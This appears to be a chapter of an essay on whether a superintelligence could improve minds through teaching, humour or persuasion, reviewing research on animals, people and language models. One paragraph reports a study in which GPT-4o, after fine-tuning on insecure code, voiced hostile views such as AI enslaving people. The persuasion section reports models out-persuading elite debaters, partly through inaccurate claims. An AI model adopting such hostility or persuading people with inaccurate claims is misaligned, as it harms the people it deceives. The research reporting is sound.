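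Harlow called this a learning set. The monkeys behaved as if they had learned to stay with an object that had food under it and switch if it didn't, whatever the two objects were. Medin reports that practice with ordinary puzzles only partly prepared monkeys for puzzles in which the experimenter moved the food to the other object partway through, even though the same rule should work there. Monkeys that had practised on colours started at chance when the puzzles changed to shapes, but then improved faster than they had on colours.

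Medin doubts that the monkeys learned a rule. He thinks a monkey learns from hundreds of rewards to expect food from objects rather than from the left or right side of the tray. It then pays attention to the two objects, and a single result is enough to make it prefer one of them. If so, the monkey has learned what to look at, which helps only with puzzles of the same kind.

Other species can do this too. In *Going back to “basics”*, Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) gave similar puzzles to hand-raised dogs and wolves. Both species needed fewer sessions as the puzzles went on, and by the 15th puzzle they guessed on the first trial but reached about 75 percent correct within a session of ten trials. Harlow's monkeys were only slightly better at that stage, so much of their later lead may have come from doing over 300 more puzzles. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* gives learning sets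 as an example of how comparisons between species can mislead, because animals differ in how they see a task and how much they want the reward.

### Tokens for "same" and "different"

The psychologist David Premack devised a test that is harder because the right answer looks nothing like the question. A chimpanzee sees a pair of identical shoes and has to choose two identical apples over an eraser and a padlock. If it first sees two different things, it has to choose the pair that don't match. Premack found that chimpanzees could do this only if he had taught them to use pieces of plastic as words.

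In *Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children*, Thompson, Rattermann and Oden (2001) report that four infant chimpanzees learned to match a lock with a lock and a cup with a cup, then matched new objects without more lessons. Despite extensive training, they never learned to match one pair of identical objects with another. Yet they did notice when two objects were alike. After playing with one identical pair, they spent less time on a second identical pair, as though they had seen it before. Premack argues in *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* that a chimpanzee only has to respond to how two objects are related to lose interest, whereas matching pairs requires it to compare one relation with another.

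In *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997) tested whether chimpanzees needed a language to pass Premack's test. Three of their chimpanzees had no language training but had worked with number tokens and learned to pick a heart-shaped token for two like objects and a diagonal bar for two unlike ones. On Premack's test, with no tokens in sight, these three scored 81, 84 and 91 percent. Sarah, Premack's most thoroughly trained chimpanzee, scored 81 percent, and one that had never used tokens scored 53 percent. The experimenters rewarded the token-trained chimpanzees for every choice, right or wrong, so they couldn't have learned the answers during the test. Christie and Gentner (2014) note that chimpanzees with such training can pass in as few as 32 trials.

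Thompson and colleagues concluded that the tokens, not language, had enabled the chimpanzees to match the pairs. A token may turn a hard comparison into an easy one. If two shoes and two apples both remind the chimpanzee of the heart token, it only has to match a heart with a heart.

The gain was large but very narrow. The tokens stood for sameness and difference, which were also what the test was about. Sarah could also complete more complicated analogies, but she had practised those too. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden report that macaque monkeys learned to use the tokens but still couldn't match pairs. Macaques also showed no sign of noticing sameness in the test that measured playing time, so the tokens may only bring out what an animal already half knows.

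Animals can also learn the task without tokens. Some chimpanzees apparently did so after thousands of trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes an experiment with 29 baboons that had no language training, a few of which succeeded after very long practice. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* describes training monkeys on seven small sets of pictures, one at a time, before testing whether they could match new ones. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues found that two hooded crows could match pairs after learning only to match single items. These results weaken the claim that symbols are necessary, but tokens still saved the chimpanzees a great deal of practice.

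Words can do something similar for children. In an experiment that Thompson, Rattermann and Oden describe, a researcher hid a sticker under one of three objects of increasing size, and the child had to look under the object in the same position in another row. Three-year-olds found it 54 percent of the time with plain objects and 32 percent with colourful, distracting ones. After the researcher taught them to call the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", they scored 89 and 79 percent, about as well as five-year-olds. One well-chosen idea can evidently save a learner years on a particular kind of problem, and a superintelligence might know many more such ideas.

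### Brain training, chess and music

A student known as SF showed how narrow human learning can be. In the late 1970s, he practised repeating strings of random digits for K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues. After about 230 hours, he could remember 79 digits instead of 7, but when they switched to letters, he could remember only about six. His working memory had stayed the same size. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times, which was no use for letters.

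Companies that sell "brain training" games claim that practice at simple memory and attention tasks sharpens the mind in general. In 2014 more than 70 scientists signed a statement disputing this, and 133 others signed a reply defending brain training. Daniel Simons and colleagues (2016) then reviewed the studies that the defenders and the companies had cited. They found extensive evidence that people improve at the games, less evidence that they improve at similar tasks, and little evidence that they improve at very different tasks or in everyday life. In one of the largest experiments, Adrian Owen and colleagues (2010) had 11,430 people train online for six weeks. The participants improved at every task they practised, but not at other tasks, even closely related ones.

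Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess and music and found that children who learned chess gained about 0.34 SD in school subjects and other mental abilities, while those who learned music gained about 0.16 SD. These gains are large for far transfer, but most of the studies compared the children with others who had no new activity, and any exciting new club might raise children's confidence or their teachers' expectations. When the comparison group had another activity and children were assigned at random, the benefit of music almost disappeared. Hardly any chess studies did both. A later trial in 100 English primary schools found that a year of chess lessons had no effect on pupils' mathematics a year afterwards.

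### Does school make people more intelligent?

School is a much longer and broader kind of training, and the evidence for it is more encouraging. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so the studies used three methods to separate the effect of schooling from the ability children already had.

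| Method | IQ points per year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had similar scores before their schooling diverged | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a law made pupils stay longer | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 |

The first two methods usually measure adults, sometimes decades after they left school. The third, which gives the highest figure, measures children still in school, so part of that gain may later fade. The gains also may not add up from year to year, since ten years at 5 points each would come to 50 points, more than 3 SD.

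Psychologists disagree about whether these points reflect greater general ability or only better performance on the skills that IQ tests use. A simple model shows how to tell the difference. Suppose a person's score on test i is

score = λᵢg + sᵢ

where g is the person's general ability, λᵢ is how much the test depends on it, and sᵢ is the skill that the test needs and others don't. If schooling raises g, every score should rise, and the tests with the largest λ should gain most. If schooling raises only some of the s's, the gains will be uneven and have little to do with λ.

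The evidence suggests that education improves some skills more than others. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) compared the IQs of about 1,100 Scots at ages 11 and 70, and found that a model in which education improved particular skills fitted the results better than one in which it raised g. Magnus Carlsson and colleagues (2015) used the more or less random dates on which 18-year-old Swedes took tests for military service. Ten more days of school raised scores on vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 0.01 SD but did not raise scores on logic or spatial reasoning. At that rate, a school year of 180 days would raise vocabulary and technical knowledge scores by 0.18 SD, or 2.7 IQ points.

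Even so, a broad set of skills is worth having, because someone who reads well and can handle fractions can learn many other things faster, even if g doesn't change. The schooling results may also explain why brain training looks so useless. If a school year of roughly 1,000 hours adds 3.4 points, the average across Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's three methods, then 20 hours of something equally effective would add 0.07 points, or less than 0.005 SD. No ordinary experiment could detect that. The trials refute the claim that a few weeks of games make people noticeably cleverer, but they can't rule out slow transfer over many years.

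### Transfer in language models

Researchers can test transfer more cleanly in a language model, because they can train one copy, leave another alone and compare the two. Including code in the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge collection of text, seems to help with other tasks. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) found that it improved small models' scores by up to 8.2 percent on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2 percent on general knowledge.

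Later training gives less consistent results. Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had models with 7 billion parameters set themselves puzzles about short programs, such as working out what a program would print or which input would produce a given result. A computer checked the answers by running the programs. This practice raised two models' average scores on mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 points, though it included no mathematics problems. Models that had practised on ordinary programming exercises improved at mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points. So transfer depended less on the subject of the exercises than on what they made the model do.

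How a model is trained also affects whether it improves at other tasks. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason, mostly on mathematics, and found that most had improved little outside it. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The copy that learned from rewards for its own answers also improved at other kinds of task, but the copy that learned by imitating written solutions often got worse at them. This fits the distillation experiments, in which student models that copied a teacher's solutions often lost existing skills.

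Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards in six fields. The models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained in another field, but they improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when they were trained on those tasks directly. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, which suggests that training in other fields helped the models use what they already knew.

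An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) makes that explanation more likely. They rewarded a mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have made the model rely more on a way of working it already had. Other families of models gained little from the same treatment. Some apparent transfer in language models may therefore resemble the effect of the chimpanzees' tokens, which also seem to have brought out an existing ability.

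Training can affect a model's behaviour in far more areas than it affects its skill. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The same code had no such effect when someone in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would write such code, and this carried over to almost any subject. A superintelligent teacher might likewise find it easier to change a pupil's attitude to all subjects than to improve their ability in all of them, though people may not generalize as the model did.

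### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some researchers think that a mind can't be good at everything, for mathematical reasons. They usually cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in several forms in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. For example, suppose that each of four switches is on or off, which makes 16 possible patterns. A learner sees that the first three are on and has to predict the fourth. Two of the 16 patterns fit what it has seen, one with the fourth switch on and one with it off. If all patterns are equally likely, "on" and "off" are equally good predictions. The same is true whatever the first three switches show, so every method of prediction is right half the time.

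The result assumes that all patterns are equally likely. If one fuse controls all four switches, patterns in which they agree will be much more common, and "on" will be the better prediction. The theorem therefore implies that a learner needs some assumptions about the world, and that a superintelligence couldn't excel at every conceivable problem. One mind could still beat people at everything they actually do, because the real world is orderly. Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue that real data in very different fields tend to follow simple patterns, and that neural networks are biased towards such patterns. They showed, for example, that a network designed for pictures could also learn from tables of numbers.

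### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, rely more heavily on the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer. They also argue that a system with limited resources should do better by concentrating on a few tasks, because a learner that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

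That last argument assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that learning any task takes 9 units of work on background shared by all the tasks and 1 unit on details specific to that task. Ten specialists would need 100 units in total, but a single learner could learn all ten tasks with 19. If only 1 unit were shared and 9 were not, the single learner would need 91, and its advantage would nearly disappear. So whether generality is wasteful depends on how much tasks have in common, which we can't learn from the theorem.

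Goldfeder and colleagues also point to practical evidence, such as "negative transfer", in which training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at one as it improves at another. Many large models now send each input to a specialized part of the network, which suggests that a single set of parameters doesn't suit everything. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that AlphaFold predicted protein shapes so well because it was built for that task, and they doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it.

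Mathematics is a partial counterexample. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialized systems earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, versions of general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the problems in English and each earned 35. Google's version had extra training in mathematics, so it was partly a specialist too, but that training built on broad knowledge.

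Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Both claims can be true, but most possible tasks are as pointless as memorizing random switches, so being unable to learn them matters little.

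The proposal Goldfeder and colleagues prefer requires a lot of transfer. They want AI systems that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and they would measure progress by how quickly a system picks up a new skill. To learn quickly, they say, it would need generic knowledge and an internal model of how the world works. Their ideal is a general learner that specializes when it has to, and much of their disagreement with Hassabis is about what should count as "general".

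### Is intelligence one quantity?

A teacher could raise "intelligence" itself only if such a thing exists. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no single scale can rank all minds. Any such scale has to give each ability a weight, and nobody has a neutral way to choose the weights. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, and another scores 60 in both. They tie if the two abilities count equally, but the first ranks as more intelligent if mathematics counts slightly more, and the second does if vision counts slightly more.

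Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses don't go together as they do in people. An image-recognition program may be excellent on ordinary photographs but misidentify them after changes too small for a person to see. They reject the common criticism that such errors prove a program understands nothing, because optical illusions fool people without making them stupid. They expect machines to keep combining superhuman abilities with surprising gaps, and think this more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything.

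The main evidence on the other side is that test scores tend to rise and fall together. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one subject usually did well in others, and psychologists have found the same pattern in mental tests ever since. If each pair of n tests has a correlation of r, a single general factor accounts for a share

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variation in scores. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.35, which is typical of people, that is about 42 percent. Language models look even more uniform. David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 of them and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation, which would take correlations of about 0.8. Many of those models were modified copies of one another, however, and the tests were few and rather alike, so the figure probably exaggerates how uniform they are.

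These correlations are a good reason to use the word "intelligence" when comparing people, or when comparing similar models. They are weaker evidence against Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who compare very different kinds of mind.

More importantly for teaching, correlated scores don't show that training one ability will improve the rest. Tall people usually have long arms and long legs, but an operation to lengthen their arms wouldn't lengthen their legs. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that a general factor could appear even if no general ability existed, because skills such as reading and reasoning might help each other grow during childhood. In that case a teacher could improve many skills by improving a few, but the brain-training results suggest that this would take years. The general factor in language models probably has a simpler cause, which is that larger models have usually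 trained on more text about everything. When Huan and colleagues' models trained mostly on mathematics, their other scores often didn't rise with their mathematics scores.

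## What could superhuman humour do to an audience or a learner?

Schooling takes years to improve a mind, but a joke or an argument can affect someone within minutes. In a Monty Python sketch first broadcast in October 1969, a writer thinks of a joke so funny that he dies laughing. His mother and the first policemen on the scene read it and die too. The British army then has the joke translated into German, with each translator seeing only one word for safety, and uses it as a weapon in the Second World War. The sketch is absurd, but it is fair to ask how strongly a superintelligence could affect people through words alone.

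The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one humans hear* (2025) that the ability to create, tell and understand a genuinely funny joke might be a sign of true general intelligence in an AI. He wrote that, as of May 2025, AI had made great progress in art, translation, games and science but could not write new jokes as good as a stand-up comedian's. One of his examples is from the chatbot Meena, which told someone that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard".

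Even that pun works only if the listener knows that Harvard is a university and that horses eat hay. Most theories of humour hold that a joke sets up an expectation and then breaks it in a way that still makes sense, so it fails if the listener sees the ending coming or can't work it out afterwards. The listener's mood also matters, and the body can only laugh so hard. Humour is therefore a useful test of what greater intelligence can achieve, because a better mind can improve the joke but still has to work within the limits of its audience.

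### How funny is AI?

In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Gorenz and Schwarz compared ChatGPT 3.5 with ordinary people on comic tasks, such as finishing an insult about a friend's singing. According to DailyAI's *AI jokes*, 200 people rated a mix of human and ChatGPT answers for funniness from 0 to 6, without knowing who had written each one. ChatGPT scored higher than 63 to 87 percent of the people who did the same task, depending on the task.

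The second part of the study compared ChatGPT with professionals. Given some headlines from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, the model wrote 20 of its own in the same style. Chortle's *chatgpt writes funnier jokes than humans* (2024) reports that students gave ChatGPT's headlines an average rating of 2.37 and The Onion's 2.49. Government Technology reports that 48.8 percent of the students preferred The Onion's headlines and 36.9 percent preferred ChatGPT's. This is impressive for a model now years out of date, but imitating a familiar style of headline is much easier than holding an audience's attention for an hour.

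Models did worse in the New Yorker's caption contest, where readers write captions for cartoons. Jack Hessel and colleagues (2023) asked AI models to match captions to the right cartoons, and the best models working from the picture scored 30 percentage points below people. When GPT-4 read a description of the cartoon and explained the joke, people preferred a human explanation more than two thirds of the time. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2024) used over 250 million ratings from the contest and found that captions by GPT-4 and Claude were less funny than those of the top human contestants. The contest's former editor, Bob Mankoff, has since worked with researchers at Koç University in Turkey on a new way to teach AI how humour works, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* (2026).

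Zhikun Wu and colleagues (2025) found that memes written entirely by AI were funnier on average than memes written by people, but people wrote the funniest ones. The difference between the average and the best matters for superhuman humour because audiences remember a comedian's best jokes and never hear the ones the comedian threw away.

Professional comedians have not been impressed so far. Piotr Mirowski and colleagues (2024) asked 20 of them to write with AI models, and one likened the results to cruise-ship comedy from the 1950s. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026) also reports that even the most advanced models often do badly unless someone customizes them extensively, and that they tend towards safe material such as wordplay and gentle satire. Its researchers gave a model a comic character after interviewing five human comedians and analysing 50 recorded routines, according to ZDNet Korea's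 *AI 코미디언이 인간보다 더 웃기다고?*. The AI comedian joked about being a machine, for example by complaining that three robot vacuum cleaners had rejected it, and paused for four seconds after each punchline. Thirty-two people found it significantly funnier than a plain version of GPT, but no human comedian took part in the comparison.

Comparable blind tests of the strongest 2026 models against professional comedians are hard to find, so the claim that AI is already as funny as a professional depends mostly on a set of headlines by an old model. Much of the evidence that AI isn't funny comes from models nearly as old. Yampolskiy's warning sign also looks less useful than it did in 2025, because AI systems have since begun to solve problems that had defeated professional mathematicians, while there is no clear evidence that they have caught up with the best comedians. A machine could apparently become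 superhuman in some important ways without first becoming very funny.

### Does a more capable model tell better jokes?

*HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranked nine models by having AI judges compare their jokes in pairs, then converted the results into chess-style ratings. It found that joke quality depended on the use of comic techniques, such as brevity and absurdity, rather than on model size alone. Models with special training in humour matched far larger ones. The machine comedian that complained about vacuum cleaners also improved through better instructions rather than a more powerful model.

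AI judges make the ranking less reliable. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) tested models at oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a witty answer to a prompt. People rated the models' answers lower than average human answers, while the models rated them at least as highly as the best human answers. The models also gave high ratings to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt. People tended to find the most empathetic answers funniest, whereas the models gave more weight to novelty.

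This poor judgement limits how much a system can gain by writing many jokes and keeping the best. Suppose the funniness of its jokes follows a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 jokes will be about 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above the system's average joke, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 SD above, and the best of a million about 4.9. But if the system chooses the joke, and its ratings have a correlation of r with the audience's, it gets only r times that gain. With a correlation of 0.2, its favourite out of 1,000 would be about 0.65 SD above average, which is less than the audience would gain by choosing its own favourite from three jokes.

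Comedians learn what an audience likes by trying new material in small clubs and dropping whatever doesn't get a laugh. A system that talked to millions of people could run far more of these trials. Its progress would depend on access to audiences as well as on intelligence.

Even perfect knowledge of people's tastes would not produce a joke that everyone found hilarious. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared the same 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on only 31.7 percent of them, when chance alone would give 25 percent. ZDNet Korea's *AI 유머 취향 분석했더니... ‘긴 글’과 ‘은어’ 좋아해*, an article written with the help of AI tools, describes a study of 57,751 votes by 276 oogiri fans. The researchers sorted the fans into seven groups by taste. Three groups liked self-mockery, while another disliked it more than almost anything else. The judgements of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5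 all differed from those of the fans as a whole, though two of the models largely matched one group.

When tastes conflict like this, the best joke for a large audience may be nobody's favourite. A joke that half the audience rates 6 out of 6 and the other half rates 0 averages 3, which is less than a bland joke that everyone rates 3.5. The psychologist Richard Wiseman encountered this problem in 2002, when he collected jokes and ratings online to find the joke with the widest appeal. The winner, about two hunters, is mildly funny to almost everyone. A superintelligence could do better by telling each person a different joke, if it knew them well enough.

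### What can laughter do to a body?

The British Medical Journal publishes real research on light-hearted subjects every Christmas. In 2013 it published Ferner and Aronson's review of the benefits and harms of laughing, *Laughter and MIRTH (Methodical Investigation of Risibility, Therapeutic and Harmful)*. According to Guts and Growth's *MIRTH Study*, they found 785 relevant papers, of which 85 described benefits, 114 described harms and 586 were about illnesses that make people laugh.

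The benefits were mostly modest. Laughing raised people's tolerance of pain, improved lung function in patients with chronic lung disease, and reduced the rise in blood sugar after a meal. Fifteen minutes of laughter burned up to 40 kilocalories. Laughter had no consistent effect on the immune system, and hospital clowns did not noticeably reduce children's distress during minor surgery. The most striking result came from a fertility clinic, where a clown dressed as a chef entertained women for about 15 minutes after embryo transfer. 36 percent of these women became pregnant, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't see him. One study of this kind isn't enough to establish such a large effect.

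People who laugh often may also live longer. *Associations of Frequency of Laughter With Risk of All-Cause Mortality* (2020) followed a general population in Japan and found that those who rarely laughed were more likely to die during the study, even after adjusting for smoking, diabetes and other risks. The researchers suggest that laughter itself protects people. But illness and loneliness also make people laugh less, and it is hard to adjust for everything that makes someone both unhappy and unhealthy.

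Hearty laughter can occasionally trigger an asthma attack, dislocate a jaw, collapse a lung or rupture the heart. Ferner and Aronson describe a woman with a heart-rhythm disorder who had taken the drug ziprasidone and died after prolonged, intense laughter. Doctors write up such cases because they are unusual, so the number of papers exaggerates the danger. In Roff Smith's *Doctors Look at Laughter in MIRTH Study* (2013), Ferner says that deaths from laughing are extremely rare, and his review with Aronson concluded that laughter carries a low risk.

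Fainting from laughter is a better-understood danger, though Nishida, Hirota and Tokeshi (2008), in *Laugh syncope as a rare sub-type of the situational syncopes*, also call it extremely rare. Hard laughter raises pressure in the chest, which probably triggers a reflex that slows the heart or widens the blood vessels, so the brain briefly gets too little blood. Abutu, El‐Din and colleagues (2025), in *When Laughter Knocks You Out*, describe a 57-year-old woman who laughed so hard with her daughter that she fainted while driving. The daughter steered the car off the road, and the woman broke her wrist. Over the next six months she avoided laughing too much and had no more attacks. In most published cases the fainting itself did no lasting harm.

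A joke is only one way of making someone laugh. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl who laughed whenever they passed a small electric current through one part of her brain while preparing her for epilepsy surgery. A stronger current made her laugh harder and for longer, and each time she gave a reason, such as how funny the doctors looked. During an outbreak of mass hysteria in Tanganyika in 1962, 95 of the 159 pupils at a girls' school had attacks of laughing and crying. The attacks lasted from a few hours to 16 days, and doctors reported no deaths.

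These cases suggest that a healthy body can withstand far more laughter than any joke has ever caused. Fainting also limits the danger, because an unconscious person stops laughing. A superhuman comedian might make a whole audience laugh as hard as people ever do, and this might harm a few vulnerable people. But nobody has found a mechanism by which a joke could kill a healthy, seated person.

### Do jokes help people learn?

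A teacher's jokes might hold a pupil's attention or make the pupil more willing to keep working. The usual evidence that jokes improve learning comes from two experiments that Avner Ziv published in 1988, with about 290 students in total. In the first, some students on a one-semester statistics course heard jokes related to the material and others had ordinary lessons. The students who heard the jokes did better in the final exam, and Ziv found the same in a psychology course. But a teacher knows which class is getting the jokes, and may teach that class with more enthusiasm.

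Other experiments have found smaller benefits or none. Robert Kaplan and Gregory Pascoe (1977) showed 508 students lectures with or without humorous examples. The humour did not affect how well they understood the lecture at the time. Six weeks later, students who had seen humorous examples remembered more, but only of the points the examples illustrated. Martin Fisher (1997) found that visitors learned more from a planetarium show without jokes than from a version with them.

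An experiment by Stephen Schmidt (1994) may explain why the benefit is so limited. People who read a mixture of funny and plain sentences remembered more of the funny ones. But when each person read only one kind, those who read funny sentences remembered no more than those who read plain ones. The humour seems to have drawn attention to some sentences at the expense of others, without increasing how much people could remember overall. A brilliant teacher could use a joke to make the most important idea in a lesson easier to remember, but would gain little by making every sentence funny.

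Jokes unrelated to the lesson may harm learning. Education researchers use the term "seductive details" for interesting additions that don't help explain the subject. NarayanKripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope (2020) combined many experiments and found that the details reduced learning by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. That loss is about as large as the average gain from a human tutor. Not all of the details were jokes.

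Humour improves how students feel about a class more reliably than it improves their learning. John Banas and colleagues (2011) reviewed four decades of research and found that students generally enjoy lessons with suitable humour and like the teacher better, but that the results for learning conflict. Over several years, enjoyment might matter more than these short experiments suggest, because a pupil who likes mathematics is more likely to keep studying it. But the evidence gives no reason to expect a superhumanly funny teacher to produce a gain close to 2 SD in any learner.

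### Laughter and play in animals

Some animals have something like laughter. In the late 1990s Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf found that rats chirp when tickled, at a pitch too high for people to hear, and will follow the hand to get more. The effect depends on the rat's state of mind. When Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht (2016) made rats anxious by putting them on a high platform under bright light, tickling produced far fewer chirps.

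Tickling can also make rats more hopeful. Rafal Rygula and colleagues (2012) taught rats to press one lever for food when they heard one tone, and another lever to avoid a shock when they heard a different tone. The researchers then played tones between the two. Rats that had chirped while someone tickled them were more likely to treat an in-between tone as the signal for food.

Sasha Winkler and colleagues (2025) used a similar test to find out how bonobos react to laughter. The bonobos learned that black boxes contained food and white ones didn't, and then saw grey boxes. They were more likely to approach a grey box after hearing a recording of bonobo laughter than after hearing another sound. The experiment included only a few bonobos, so it is weak evidence about the species, but it suggests that laughter alone can improve an ape's mood.

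Apes also tease one another. Isabelle Laumer and colleagues (2024) watched 75 hours of video of orangutans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas and found 142 clear cases of playful teasing. An ape might hold out an object and pull it away, or poke another ape and then watch its face. Teasing well, like joking, requires some idea of what the other individual expects.

None of this is evidence that an animal can understand a joke. The rats responded to touch and the bonobos to a familiar sound, and an ape can enjoy a tease without working out why an unexpected ending makes sense. A superintelligence would probably have to amuse a rat by tickling it skilfully. It might also use play to put an animal in a better mood for training, and so get more out of the abilities the animal already has.

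### Can anyone talk a dog out of a bone?

Humour can make people easier to influence. Ferner and Aronson cite an experiment in which it weakened people's resistance to advertising and made them prefer a brand. Researchers have measured persuasion much more thoroughly than humour, so persuasion is a better test of how much one mind can influence another.

Barak and Edelman's challenge was to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. If being much more intelligent helps so little with that, a superintelligence's advantage over people might be of little use too.

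Critics reply that the dog resists because it can't understand an argument. A rock is even harder to persuade, but that doesn't mean it has a strong will. People understand language, care about distant events and worry about their reputations, so a persuader has many more ways to influence them. The critics also point out that people rarely try hard to get the bone. Trainers do teach dogs to give up things they want, and an adult could quickly separate a child from a toy by inventing a terrifying monster that lives inside it, though most adults don't because it would be cruel.

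These replies show that the analogy fails, but not that people are easy to persuade. A person can also notice a trick, ask a friend for advice or walk away. We need experiments to find out how much a cleverer persuader would gain.

### Are larger models more persuasive?

Early experiments found that making language models larger did little to make them more persuasive. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write messages about American politics and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, and once a model can do that, making it larger adds little.

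Conversation persuades people more than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a message it had written in advance. Across the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.59 points to the change in opinion. At that rate, raising the change from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much computing power.

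Better training and instructions made chatbots more persuasive with much less additional computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade the person most. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Choosing among replies worked because the second model had been trained on real people's reactions, which a machine that judges its own jokes lacks.

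Giving the models access to people's views and backgrounds increased the effect by less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked much better, although the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A superintelligence might use personal information far better than these models did, but the results give no evidence that each person has a secret weakness that the right words would exploit.

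### AI against expert persuaders

In the most demanding test so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The table shows how many points each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

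| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people reliably did better than the AI models. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

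The AI's main advantage was how quickly it could produce information. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across groups of people and AI models, those that made more claims were generally more persuasive, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones. So these models had not found arguments that were much more persuasive for their length than the best human ones.

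This advantage can't grow much further in a conversation of the same length. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical 14-minute chat. An adult reads about 240 words a minute, so the reader could have read at most 3,400 words, even without stopping to reply. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Another doubling would therefore add little, and the reader would hardly have time to read it. Further gains would have to come from something else, such as better arguments or longer conversations.

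Coaching the debaters tested whether people can learn a superhuman skill. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54 percent more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. Go players improved by studying programs that beat them, because they could memorize and use the programs' moves. The debaters could see what the AI did but couldn't type fast enough to do the same.

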